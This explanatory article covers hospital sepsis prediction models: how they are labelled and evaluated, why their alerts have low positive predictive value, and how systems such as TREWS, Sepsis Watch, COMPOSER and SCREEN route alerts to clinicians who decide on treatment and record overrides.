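# Sepsis Alerts with a Clinician in Charge: How Hospital Prediction Models Propose, Clinicians Decide, and Overrides Are Recorded

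## Sepsis, risk scores and hospital alerts

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Almost any infection can lead to it, including pneumonia, a urinary infection or an infected wound. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline for adults, puts the yearly toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths.

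Many hospitals now run software that uses patients' electronic records to score their risk of sepsis. When a patient's score crosses a set threshold, the software sends staff an alert. A doctor or nurse then looks at the patient and decides what to do, and may well conclude that the patient does not have sepsis.

### Why sepsis is hard to recognise

Fever, a fast pulse, fast breathing and confusion are signs of sepsis, but also of many other conditions that bring people to hospital. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views on sepsis care. The workers repeatedly mentioned vague signs, heavy workloads, gaps in knowledge and too little time with each patient. They also often didn't know a patient's usual condition. A nurse meeting an elderly patient for the first time, for example, cannot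 easily tell whether his confusion is new.

Prescott and colleagues advise against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test. In a blood culture, the laboratory tries to grow microbes from a sample of the patient's blood. They report that these cultures are positive in only 10–20% of patients with sepsis, and that doctors identify a responsible organism by any method in 60–70%.

### Sepsis-3, SOFA and the missing gold standard

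For about 25 years, doctors used a 1991 definition of sepsis that required an infection and at least two of four signs of inflammation, together called the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). The signs are a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. Many hospital patients have at least two of these signs without ever having an infection. The two-sign requirement also missed one in eight intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection and a newly failing organ.

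Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, defined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, shifting the emphasis from inflammation to organ damage. They measured the dysfunction with an existing scale, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. For instance, a platelet count below 150,000 per microlitre of blood scores one point, and a count below 20,000 scores four. A patient with a suspected infection whose total rises by two points or more has sepsis and a roughly 10% risk of dying in hospital. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the patient needs drugs to keep blood pressure up and has a raised level of lactate in the blood even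 after adequate fluids. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

Singer and colleagues acknowledged that no gold-standard test for sepsis exists, so there is no independent way to check whether the definition has classified a given patient correctly.

Researchers who want to train or test a model still need to label every patient as having sepsis or not, so they turn Sepsis-3 into rules for searching records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. An infection counted as suspected if a clinician had ordered a culture of some body fluid and the patient had received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them between 72 hours before the order and 24 hours after it. The patient was labeled as having sepsis if there was also a two-point rise in SOFA between 48 hours before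 the suspicion and 24 hours after it. The label therefore depends partly on what staff did. A patient whom nobody cultured or treated cannot count as a case, however ill. Someone with an inflamed pancreas may count as one after getting cultures and precautionary antibiotics.

The sepsis label also changes when the scoring scale is revised. An updated score, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 with new thresholds, chiefly for the lungs and kidneys. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to the records of 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. The two versions agreed on about 90% of patients, while 3.5% were septic only by the old score and 6.8% only by the new one. Of the patients on whom the scores disagreed, 8–9% died in intensive care, compared with 6.7% of those whom neither score classified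 as septic and 15.6% of those whom both did. The convention therefore tracks real differences in risk, but its cutoff falls among moderately sick patients, and a committee's revision of the points changes the label for roughly one in ten. Any figure for a sepsis model's accuracy measures agreement with a convention of this kind.

### Treatment, delay and overtreatment

Once staff suspect sepsis, the first steps are fairly standard. They draw blood cultures, if possible before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can prevent the culture from detecting the organism. In one study of 325 patients that Prescott and colleagues cite, the share of positive cultures fell from 31% before treatment to 19% about 70 minutes after it. Staff also measure lactate, which rises when tissues get too little blood. They give antibiotics, ideally within an hour if the patient is in shock or probably has sepsis.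 If sepsis is merely possible and there is no shock, the guideline allows up to three hours of rapid investigation first. If infection looks unlikely, it suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient. Patients with shock or poor circulation also get intravenous fluid, at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg.

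Prescott said in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that "the faster you can diagnose sepsis and initiate treatment, the better patients do". The evidence behind the guideline is less certain. The panel pooled 44 observational studies and two randomised trials. Patients who got antibiotics sooner died less often, most consistently those in septic shock, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no difference, and most of the studies adjusted poorly for how sick patients were at the start. Neither trial found that earlier treatment saved lives, though most of their patients were not in shock and time to treatment in the two arms differed by well under three hours. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low but still recommended speed because sepsis kills so many people. This is a slight problem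 for alerts, because the case for speed is strongest in shock, and staff are probably least likely to overlook patients in shock.

Treating people for sepsis they do not have also does harm. Of the patients whom doctors initially treat for sepsis, 10–30% turn out to have a condition that is not infectious or not bacterial. Antibiotics do not help these patients, but still promote resistance, disturb the gut's normal bacteria and cause side effects. The harm from fluids is more disputed. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case against a fixed volume for everyone, which is that too much fluid can make tissues swell and strain a weak heart or weak lungs. Prescott and colleagues reply that harm generally appears at far larger volumes than the guideline's. In one trial that suggested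 harm, the more heavily treated patients received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, at least 70 mL/kg.

### Screening advice and the SEP-1 measure

The 2026 guideline strongly recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis, as part of a wider programme with standard treatment procedures. Most American hospitals already have standard screening protocols, according to the CDC's 2025 survey, *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*.

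The tools the guideline names are simple rules that a nurse can work out at the bedside. One is SIRS, which was formerly used to define sepsis and is now a screening aid. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and its revision, NEWS2, add up points for how far each vital sign is from normal. Their designers meant them to catch deterioration from any cause. The quick SOFA (qSOFA) has three items: a breathing rate of 22 or more, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and altered mental state. A patient with at least two of these screens positive. Prescott and colleagues recommend NEWS, NEWS2, SIRS or a similar score over qSOFA as a single screening tool because qSOFA misses too many cases, although a large trial of electronic alerts based on qSOFA reported fewer deaths. They make no recommendation on artificial intelligence, which they leave to future comparative studies.

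American hospitals have another reason to recognise sepsis early, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the largest public insurance programmes, grades them on a measure called SEP-1. It requires a lactate test, blood cultures before antibiotics, prompt broad-spectrum antibiotics and, where the patient's condition calls for them, a set volume of fluid, drugs to raise blood pressure and a repeat lactate test. Each step has a time limit, and missing one can make the whole case count as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues put average compliance at about 49%. They also cite a three-hospital study in which the staff who review charts for the measure agreed on "time zero", when sepsis began and the clock started, in only 36% of cases. SEP-1 remains in force, and in May Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) notice announced training on version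 5.18a.

### From data to alert

An automated system uses the vital signs, laboratory results, age and medication in the patient's electronic record, and some systems also use the text of clinical notes. It can use a value only after someone has measured and entered it.

Software then turns these inputs into a score. It may apply one of the bedside rules, whose items and cut-offs experts chose in advance, or it may use a trained model. Developers train a model by running an algorithm on labelled past records to find the combination of inputs that best separates septic patients from the rest. The Epic Sepsis Model, a trained model from the company that supplies many American hospitals with their record software, has had two designs. The first was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability. The second, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees,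 a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025.

In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the Epic model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores.

Someone has to choose the score threshold that triggers an alert, and the right threshold differs between hospitals. With the same model fine-tuned on each site's past patients, flagging 60% of sepsis cases would have required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

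When a patient's score crosses the threshold, the system alerts a nurse, a doctor or a dedicated response team, depending on the hospital. A patient who stays above the threshold would trigger a new alert every 15 minutes, so a hospital may mute further alerts on that patient for a set period. Wong and colleagues simulated a muting period of eight hours. A hospital can also run a model in silent mode, which computes scores for live patients without showing the scores to staff. These four sites did this with the first Epic model after switching to the second.

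### Measuring accuracy when the condition is rare

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Raising the threshold improves specificity but lowers sensitivity.

Neither number tells a nurse what she most wants to know, which is how likely the patient in front of her is to have sepsis now that the alert has fired. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition. It depends on the prevalence, the share of all patients who have it:

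PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Its inverse, 1 ÷ PPV, is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case, called the number needed to evaluate.

The Michigan results give a worked example. In the hospital stays that Wong and colleagues analysed there, prevalence was 4.1%, sensitivity 60% and specificity 83%. Scaled to 10,000 stays, that comes to:

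| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 246 ÷ 1,876, or 13%, and the number needed to evaluate is about eight. False alerts far outnumber true ones because the 17% false-positive rate applies to a group 23 times as large as the group with sepsis. If one patient in five had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 47%. At Michigan's actual prevalence, specificity would have to reach about 97.4% for half the flagged patients to have sepsis.

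The PPV of a simple rule also depends on how common sepsis is. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of more than 221,000 ambulance records in which NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 82%. Its sensitivity was higher than the Michigan figure and its specificity was about the same, yet its PPV was 6.5%. By the formula, these figures imply that about 17 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, less than half the Michigan rate.

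Papers on prediction models usually lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds and doesn't account for how common sepsis is, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how a model's alerts will perform on a ward. At Michigan, the AUROC was a respectable 0.82, yet seven out of eight flagged stays were false alarms.

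A model's measured performance also depends on the unit of analysis. An encounter-level analysis evaluates the model once per hospital stay, based on whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. A prediction-level analysis evaluates every score, based on whether sepsis followed within a fixed time. At Michigan, with the threshold unchanged, staff would have had to check 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

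## How the decision is divided between model and clinician

The best-documented sepsis systems share one arrangement. Software may suggest that a patient has sepsis, but only a clinician can act on the suggestion by ordering treatment. "Propose-and-dispose" is a handy description of this, though not an established term in sepsis research. The arrangement has seven parts:

1. a scorer, which is the fixed rule or trained model that turns a patient's record into a number
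2. an alert rule, which sets the threshold, the exempt patients and the length of any muting
3. a recipient
4. a set of dispositions, the answers that the recipient may record, such as confirm, dismiss or postpone
5. a reserved step that only an authorised clinician can take, in this case ordering treatment
6. a rule for unanswered alerts
7. a log of alerts and answers

How the decision is divided depends most on which step is reserved for the clinician and what happens when an alert goes unanswered. Suppose an alert fires at three in the morning and nobody looks at it. If nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts, the software has only made a proposal. If someone draws blood anyway, the software has started a process that a clinician can still stop but did not approve.

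A hospital can also simply display the score. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of how hospitals deliver predictions, describes scores that sit on a dashboard for clinicians to look at when they like. This interrupts nobody, but staff can easily miss the score. It also leaves no decision to log, so the record doesn't show whether a doctor saw a high score and disagreed with it or never opened the page.

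A pop-up may instead lock the screen until somebody answers it, and Amusa and colleagues found this to be the most common kind of alert. The lock makes an alert harder to ignore, but it does not change who decides or ensure that anyone thinks about the answer. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), an interview study of 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, one clinician recalled often dismissing the sepsis pop-up "just to get it off the screen".

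Under a nurse protocol, doctors agree in advance on steps for any patient who meets certain criteria, and nurses start those steps without asking a doctor. If a model's flag counts as meeting the criteria, the flag alone is enough for a nurse to draw blood. The doctors made this decision earlier, for a category of patients, without knowing the individual patient.

None of the systems below orders antibiotics automatically. *Human-Centered Sepsis Management in Clinical Work Systems* proposes an "agentic" system that would interpret incoming data and coordinate tasks, but even there clinicians would supervise the interventions.

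### Where the alerts go

Johns Hopkins researchers trained the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) on five years of records from three hospitals. It alerts whoever is treating the patient by showing an icon in their patient list, without a pop-up, and the hospital has no dedicated staff to monitor the scores. Clicking the icon opens a page that lists the measurements behind the score, with stars beside the most influential ones. The page has sections for nurses, for treatment and for "providers", meaning doctors and others with authority to prescribe. All users can see every section, but only providers can place orders. A nurse can review an alert first and pass it on to a provider.

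Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. All of them preferred it to the hospital's previous alert, an Epic pop-up that fired whenever a patient had two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction. One doctor found the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to reorder lactate even after a provider had indicated that the patient did not have sepsis. The interviewees were a small group who had agreed to talk, and two of the authors stand to earn money from the system's licence, so the unanimous preference is perhaps weaker evidence than it looks.

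After feedback from clinicians, the developers also held back each TREWS alert at this hospital until the patient's record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. An earlier alert might have given doctors some more time, but a doctor who examined the patient and found nothing wrong would have only the score to go on. Henry and colleagues think doctors would reject many such alerts and come to trust the system less.

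Duke University Hospital took nearly the opposite approach with Sepsis Watch. Earlier alerts at Duke had worn out the staff without improving outcomes, so the designers sent the new ones to someone outside the emergency department. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe how a rapid response nurse, who looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitors the emergency department's patients on a tablet. A black card marks a patient who already meets the sepsis criteria. A red card marks one at high risk of meeting them, which *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* defines as within the next four hours. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every patient with either card. A patient goes onto the treatment list only after the attending physician,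 the senior doctor responsible, reviews and confirms the case. The emergency staff then carry out all the treatment.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the written criteria, and the deep-learning model that Sepsis Watch is known for rated about 7 as high risk. The model therefore accounted for only about a third of the patients the nurse had to call about.

COMPOSER, a neural network at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, alerts the patient's nurse. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that an emergency doctor may have 15–20 patients at once and can miss an advisory that appears only when somebody opens the chart. Nurses open charts frequently. The advisory gives the model's main reasons, and the nurse can respond by promising to notify the doctor immediately, using a chat window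 in the same place.

COMPOSER can also abstain. It uses conformal prediction, a method that checks whether a new patient's data resemble the training cases closely enough for a reliable score. If they do not, perhaps because of a typing error or an unfamiliar combination of conditions, the software labels the case "indeterminate". Boussina and colleagues cite a 75% reduction in false alarms from this. But staff have to spot sepsis in the indeterminate patients without the software's help. Unless the chart also shows the label, a nurse who gets no alert cannot tell whether the patient scored low or got no usable score.

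The SCREEN trial tested an alert with more recipients, on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert uses qSOFA, a three-item bedside rule, rather than a trained model. Each alert goes to three people, according to the trial protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021). The bedside nurse gets a pop-up and must tell the medical team and document that a doctor has received the message. The doctor gets a pop-up on opening the patient's file. The charge nurse, who runs the ward, gets an audible message on an iPod. Managers can look up what share of alerts the nurses passed on and the doctors assessed, and they get a report every two weeks. The treating team still decides how to manage the patient.

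The four systems also differ in the answers they accept and in what follows from silence:

| System | Who answers | Answers on offer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Provider | Confirm, dismiss, or pause until there is more information | No treatment starts; the provider may still act without using the page |
| Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurse, then attending physician | Screened, monitoring or treatment list | The patient stays in view on the first list |
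| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | No infection suspected (8 hours' muting), work-up or treatment in progress (12 hours), will notify doctor (12 hours) | The log shows "no acknowledgement" |
| SCREEN | Bedside nurse and doctor | Doctor: sepsis (24 hours' muting), not sepsis (12 hours), remind me later, not my patient's team | The gap shows up in the ward's figures |

In both COMPOSER and SCREEN, a clinician's "no" mutes the alert for less time than a "yes", so a clinician who disagrees with the software can be alerted again sooner. This makes sense because a patient without sepsis in the morning may have it by evening, while clinicians don't need a second reminder about a patient already on antibiotics. A separate deterioration tool at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation always mutes alerts about a patient for six hours after paging staff, while new data come in.

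SCREEN puts the most pressure on staff to respond. If a doctor chooses "remind me later", the pop-up reappears each time any doctor opens the file. TREWS puts the least pressure on staff, and about 11% of its alerts never got a response. Neither system starts treatment when an alert goes unanswered.

Epic does not fit neatly into the table because it supplies the alert system and hospitals choose many of its components. Epic's chief executive says its records cover 54% of patients in the United States, a figure that the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) repeats. The COMPOSER advisory is an Epic alert that uses another group's model. Hospitals can also send the same Epic score to different people. The Epic Deterioration Index is a general score for patients who are getting worse, whether or not they have sepsis. *Effectiveness of an Artificial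 Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied four general medicine units at one academic hospital, where a high score triggered a joint procedure for nurses and physicians. At RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, the alert bypasses the ward staff.

### Three hard cases

In a 2026 NEJM AI paper, Thomas Nahass, an intensive care doctor at RWJBarnabas, and colleagues evaluated that arrangement at 11 hospitals. The software rescores patients every 15 minutes and automatically notifies the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk band (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The score uses 31 items from the patient's record, and the highest band starts at about 60 out of 100, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). The planners sent alerts to the response team rather than the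 attending doctor or bedside nurse to limit paperwork and avoid delay, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review. Team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

After the rollout, the team was active in 37.5% of high-risk stays (those with a score in the top band), up from 25.3% before, so a high score did not automatically activate the team. In the other high-risk stays, the team presumably often checked the chart and judged a visit unnecessary, though some members may have missed the message.

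A clinician therefore still decides on treatment at RWJBarnabas. The software makes a smaller decision, whether to ask the specialists to look at a patient, and neither the nurse nor the attending doctor can veto that request in advance. By contrast, in a surgical intensive care unit that Amusa and colleagues describe, a nurse who saw the sepsis advisory decided whether to page the resident doctor, the pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside. Automating this step seems reasonable because an unnecessary visit takes up some of a skilled team's time but does the patient little harm, and transfers to intensive care at RWJBarnabas did not rise significantly.

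The consequences of refusing an alert are harder to judge. If a team member doesn't go to see a patient and the patient then dies, there is a timestamped text message on the phone. RWJBarnabas has a written guideline that the tool supplements clinicians' judgement and does not replace it. The guideline will reassure the team only if managers uphold it after a bad outcome.

Nurses may have less freedom to refuse than doctors. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Her objection was sensible because leukaemia disturbs the white cell count, one of the four SIRS signs. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any flagged patient, and she needed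 a doctor's approval to override it, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Here the protocol goes ahead unless a doctor calls it off, so a clinician doesn't have to approve the steps it covers. The doctor formally has the final say, but stopping the protocol takes both a nurse who disagrees with the flag and a doctor who agrees with the nurse. The nurse can follow the protocol without explanation, whereas refusing means calling a busy doctor and risking being wrong. The Journal also raised the question of whether nurses should be disciplined for wrong decisions.

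Such rules can be defended because nurses miss sepsis too, and a rule without exceptions is quick to apply and easy to audit. A wrong flag usually does little harm if the protocol stops at blood tests, but it can do more if the protocol extends to fluids. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* records a nurse's account of an episode at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A sepsis alert reportedly prompted staff to move towards giving intravenous fluid to a patient on dialysis, whose kidneys could not be relied on to clear it, and a clinician intervened. Both stories are individual nurses' accounts, and they don't show how often this happens.

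At UC San Diego the nurse has more power. An answer of "no infection suspected" mutes the COMPOSER advisory for eight hours, and the doctor is not automatically told. This spares doctors many false alarms but lets the nurse decide whether to involve them. Boussina and colleagues used their data on patients who had sepsis to estimate the expected time from triage to antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with a given set of other illnesses. It was 14.5 hours if the nurse had answered "no infection suspected" and 7.7 hours if the nurse had promised to notify the doctor. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the patients, because faint signs of infection will mislead a doctor as well as a nurse.

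An alert is easier to refuse when it comes with reasons, as it does in TREWS and COMPOSER. A nurse who cannot tell what triggered an alert can hardly explain to a doctor why it is wrong. In 2023, UC Davis also introduced the BioButton, a wearable sensor that tracks vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Scientific American reports that nurses there, including Beebe, often found its alerts hard to interpret.

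Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections on AI in a new collectively bargained contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). A right to override is of little use if nurses can't reach anyone who has it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) begins with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone on staff with the power to override the scheduling software.

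The third hard case is the order set, a prepared list of orders that a doctor can sign together, such as the usual first tests and treatments for sepsis. Amusa and colleagues describe an alert that links to an order set but requires the clinician to tick a box before it opens, so the model clearly proposes and the clinician decides.

Suppose the hospital has ticked every order in advance. The doctor still has to sign, and an unanswered alert still triggers no orders, so the arrangement passes both tests. But accepting everything takes one click, while to leave out the fluid for a patient with a weak heart, the doctor has to notice that line and untick it. A hurried doctor will probably sign the list as it stands. Whoever chose the defaults then makes much of the decision, and in an American hospital that person probably had SEP-1 in mind.

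Preselected orders guard against forgotten steps. Before Sepsis Watch, clinical leaders at Duke found that patients often received individual items of the recommended treatment, but staff often failed to complete the follow-up items due at three and six hours. A hospital could get much of the benefit by preselecting only the tests and leaving the clinician to select drugs and fluids.

### Bedside or central review

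The hospital must also choose whether to alert bedside staff directly or have someone elsewhere check the alerts first. Central review takes a skilled nurse's time. Duke added this work to its rapid response nurses' existing duties. The designers settled on up to four high-risk alerts an hour as a suitable load for one nurse. Building the system took about 8,000 staff hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and trainees. Duke Health paid for all development and integration, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019).

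Each nurse handles far fewer alerts under bedside review. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so a nurse in San Diego saw one roughly every 18 days. The nurses covering Duke's emergency department handled about 21 patients a day between them, so they must get far more practice at telling good alerts from bad ones.

Delay can arise in either arrangement. Nobody sees a bedside alert until they look at the record. Providers answered 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. More than a quarter were still unanswered after three hours, when a patient with sepsis should already be receiving antibiotics. This is still a good result. Henry and colleagues note that with most systems, users respond to only 6–45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff.

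A central nurse is more likely to be watching, but then has to reach the right person by phone. At Duke, the rapid response nurse at first called a charge nurse in the emergency department, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The team soon dropped that step and had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. They also changed the record system to show which doctor was covering each patient, so the nurse knew whom to call.

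Bedside staff know the patient better than a central reviewer, who reads much the same record that the model has already processed. An experienced reviewer can discount a fast pulse that the notes explain, but cannot see that the patient looks grey or is less alert than an hour ago. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," an emergency doctor told Henry and colleagues, and the same applies to a nurse reviewing records on another floor. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), nurses reviewed the records of high-risk patients remotely and contacted rapid response teams inside the hospitals. The nurses could filter the alerts, but somebody still had to go and look at the patient.

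Central review also adds another person who might be responsible if things go wrong. To deal with this, the Duke designers gave the attending physician the final say and had the rapid response nurse write a note in the record for every patient confirmed as needing treatment. They avoided the phrase "code sepsis" because a specialised team shares the patient's care in emergencies such as a stroke, whereas the emergency staff were to handle all of the care for sepsis.

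Bedside alerts can reach people who lack the responsibility or authority to act on them. Many doctors may open a patient's file, so SCREEN needs an answer for those outside the treating team. A nurse may get an alert but have no authority to order anything, and some of the Pennsylvania clinicians thought alerts were less useful for nurses for that reason.

None of these hospitals compared the two routes using the same sepsis model, so the choice depends largely on local conditions. Central review probably makes most sense where ward staff have stopped answering alerts and a response team has time to spare. A hospital without such a team would do better to copy TREWS and send fewer, later alerts that a doctor can verify at the bedside.

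## False alerts and alert fatigue

An alert is false if the patient does not go on to develop sepsis, and useless if staff have already recognised the patient's sepsis. Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond to fewer alerts, or respond with less care, because they have had too many alerts or too many bad ones. Researchers can count false and useless alerts from patient records alone, but to show fatigue they also have to find out what staff did with the alerts and whether they did less as they received more alerts.

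Papers on sepsis models often count alerts without measuring how clinicians respond to them. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above chance. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, for a PPV of 12% and a sensitivity of 33%. The researchers wrote that this created "a large burden of alert fatigue". They may well have been right, but they didn't measure how staff responded, and their figures would have been the same if staff had carefully checked every flagged patient.

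Many of the true alerts were probably useless. Of the 843 flagged patients who had sepsis, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff treated the other 660 promptly, though the score may have prompted some of that treatment. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged stays to find one case of sepsis, but 38 to find one in which the alert could have sped up treatment.

These results are now historical, but they explain why hospitals are wary of vendors' figures. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for this model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Part of the gap exists because Epic had labeled sepsis cases using billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called "imprecise" in Michigan Medicine's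 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between hospitals, almost none of which were due to chance, according to the meta-analysis. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients tend to have abnormal measurements even without sepsis, so sepsis is harder to distinguish. This is a problem because hospitals with many very sick patients also have the most sepsis to detect.

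### Epic's second model

Wong and colleagues published the largest test of the second model in February 2026, covering 227,091 stays in four American health systems that had each tuned the model on their own past patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before sepsis began.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
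|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts to check per case at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The second model is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and the first, older model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Even at the second model's best site, about three in four flagged stays were false alarms.

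PPV depends on how common sepsis is as well as on how well the model performs. By the PPV formula, Michigan's PPV would have been 19% instead of 13% if it had kept its specificity but had Oregon's sepsis rate. About half the gap between the two hospitals therefore comes from their different sepsis rates. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity of the four sites, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because its patients had sepsis less than a third as often.

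The sensitivity of 60% overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model warned of in advance. In a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These were 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. With them included, the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of Michigan's cases. Staff could hardly have expected a warning about someone who arrived with sepsis, but a hospital may not realise that the 60% figure excludes these patients.

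Accuracy may also look better than it is because doctors were seeing the alerts. A doctor who gets an alert may order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, and those orders help to satisfy the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as a case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common than before the new model arrived, which suggests that switching models did not add cases. But the old model had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the comparison does not measure how many cases alerts in general had added.

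### Counting patients or counting alerts

The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of up to 6.5, although they describe the same model at the same threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied why the unit of analysis matters so much in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the general version of the second Epic model, without local tuning, in silent mode on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals and analysed the scores in two ways.

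The patient-level analysis, called encounter-level in other papers, used one score per stay. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

For each hour of a stay, the prediction-level analysis took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62. The PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

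Suppose a man with a broken hip triggers alerts on Monday and Tuesday, when he has no infection, and again on Thursday, two hours before he develops sepsis. The patient-level analysis counts this as a success and excludes the first two alerts because they fall outside the eight-hour window, even though a nurse had to deal with both. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

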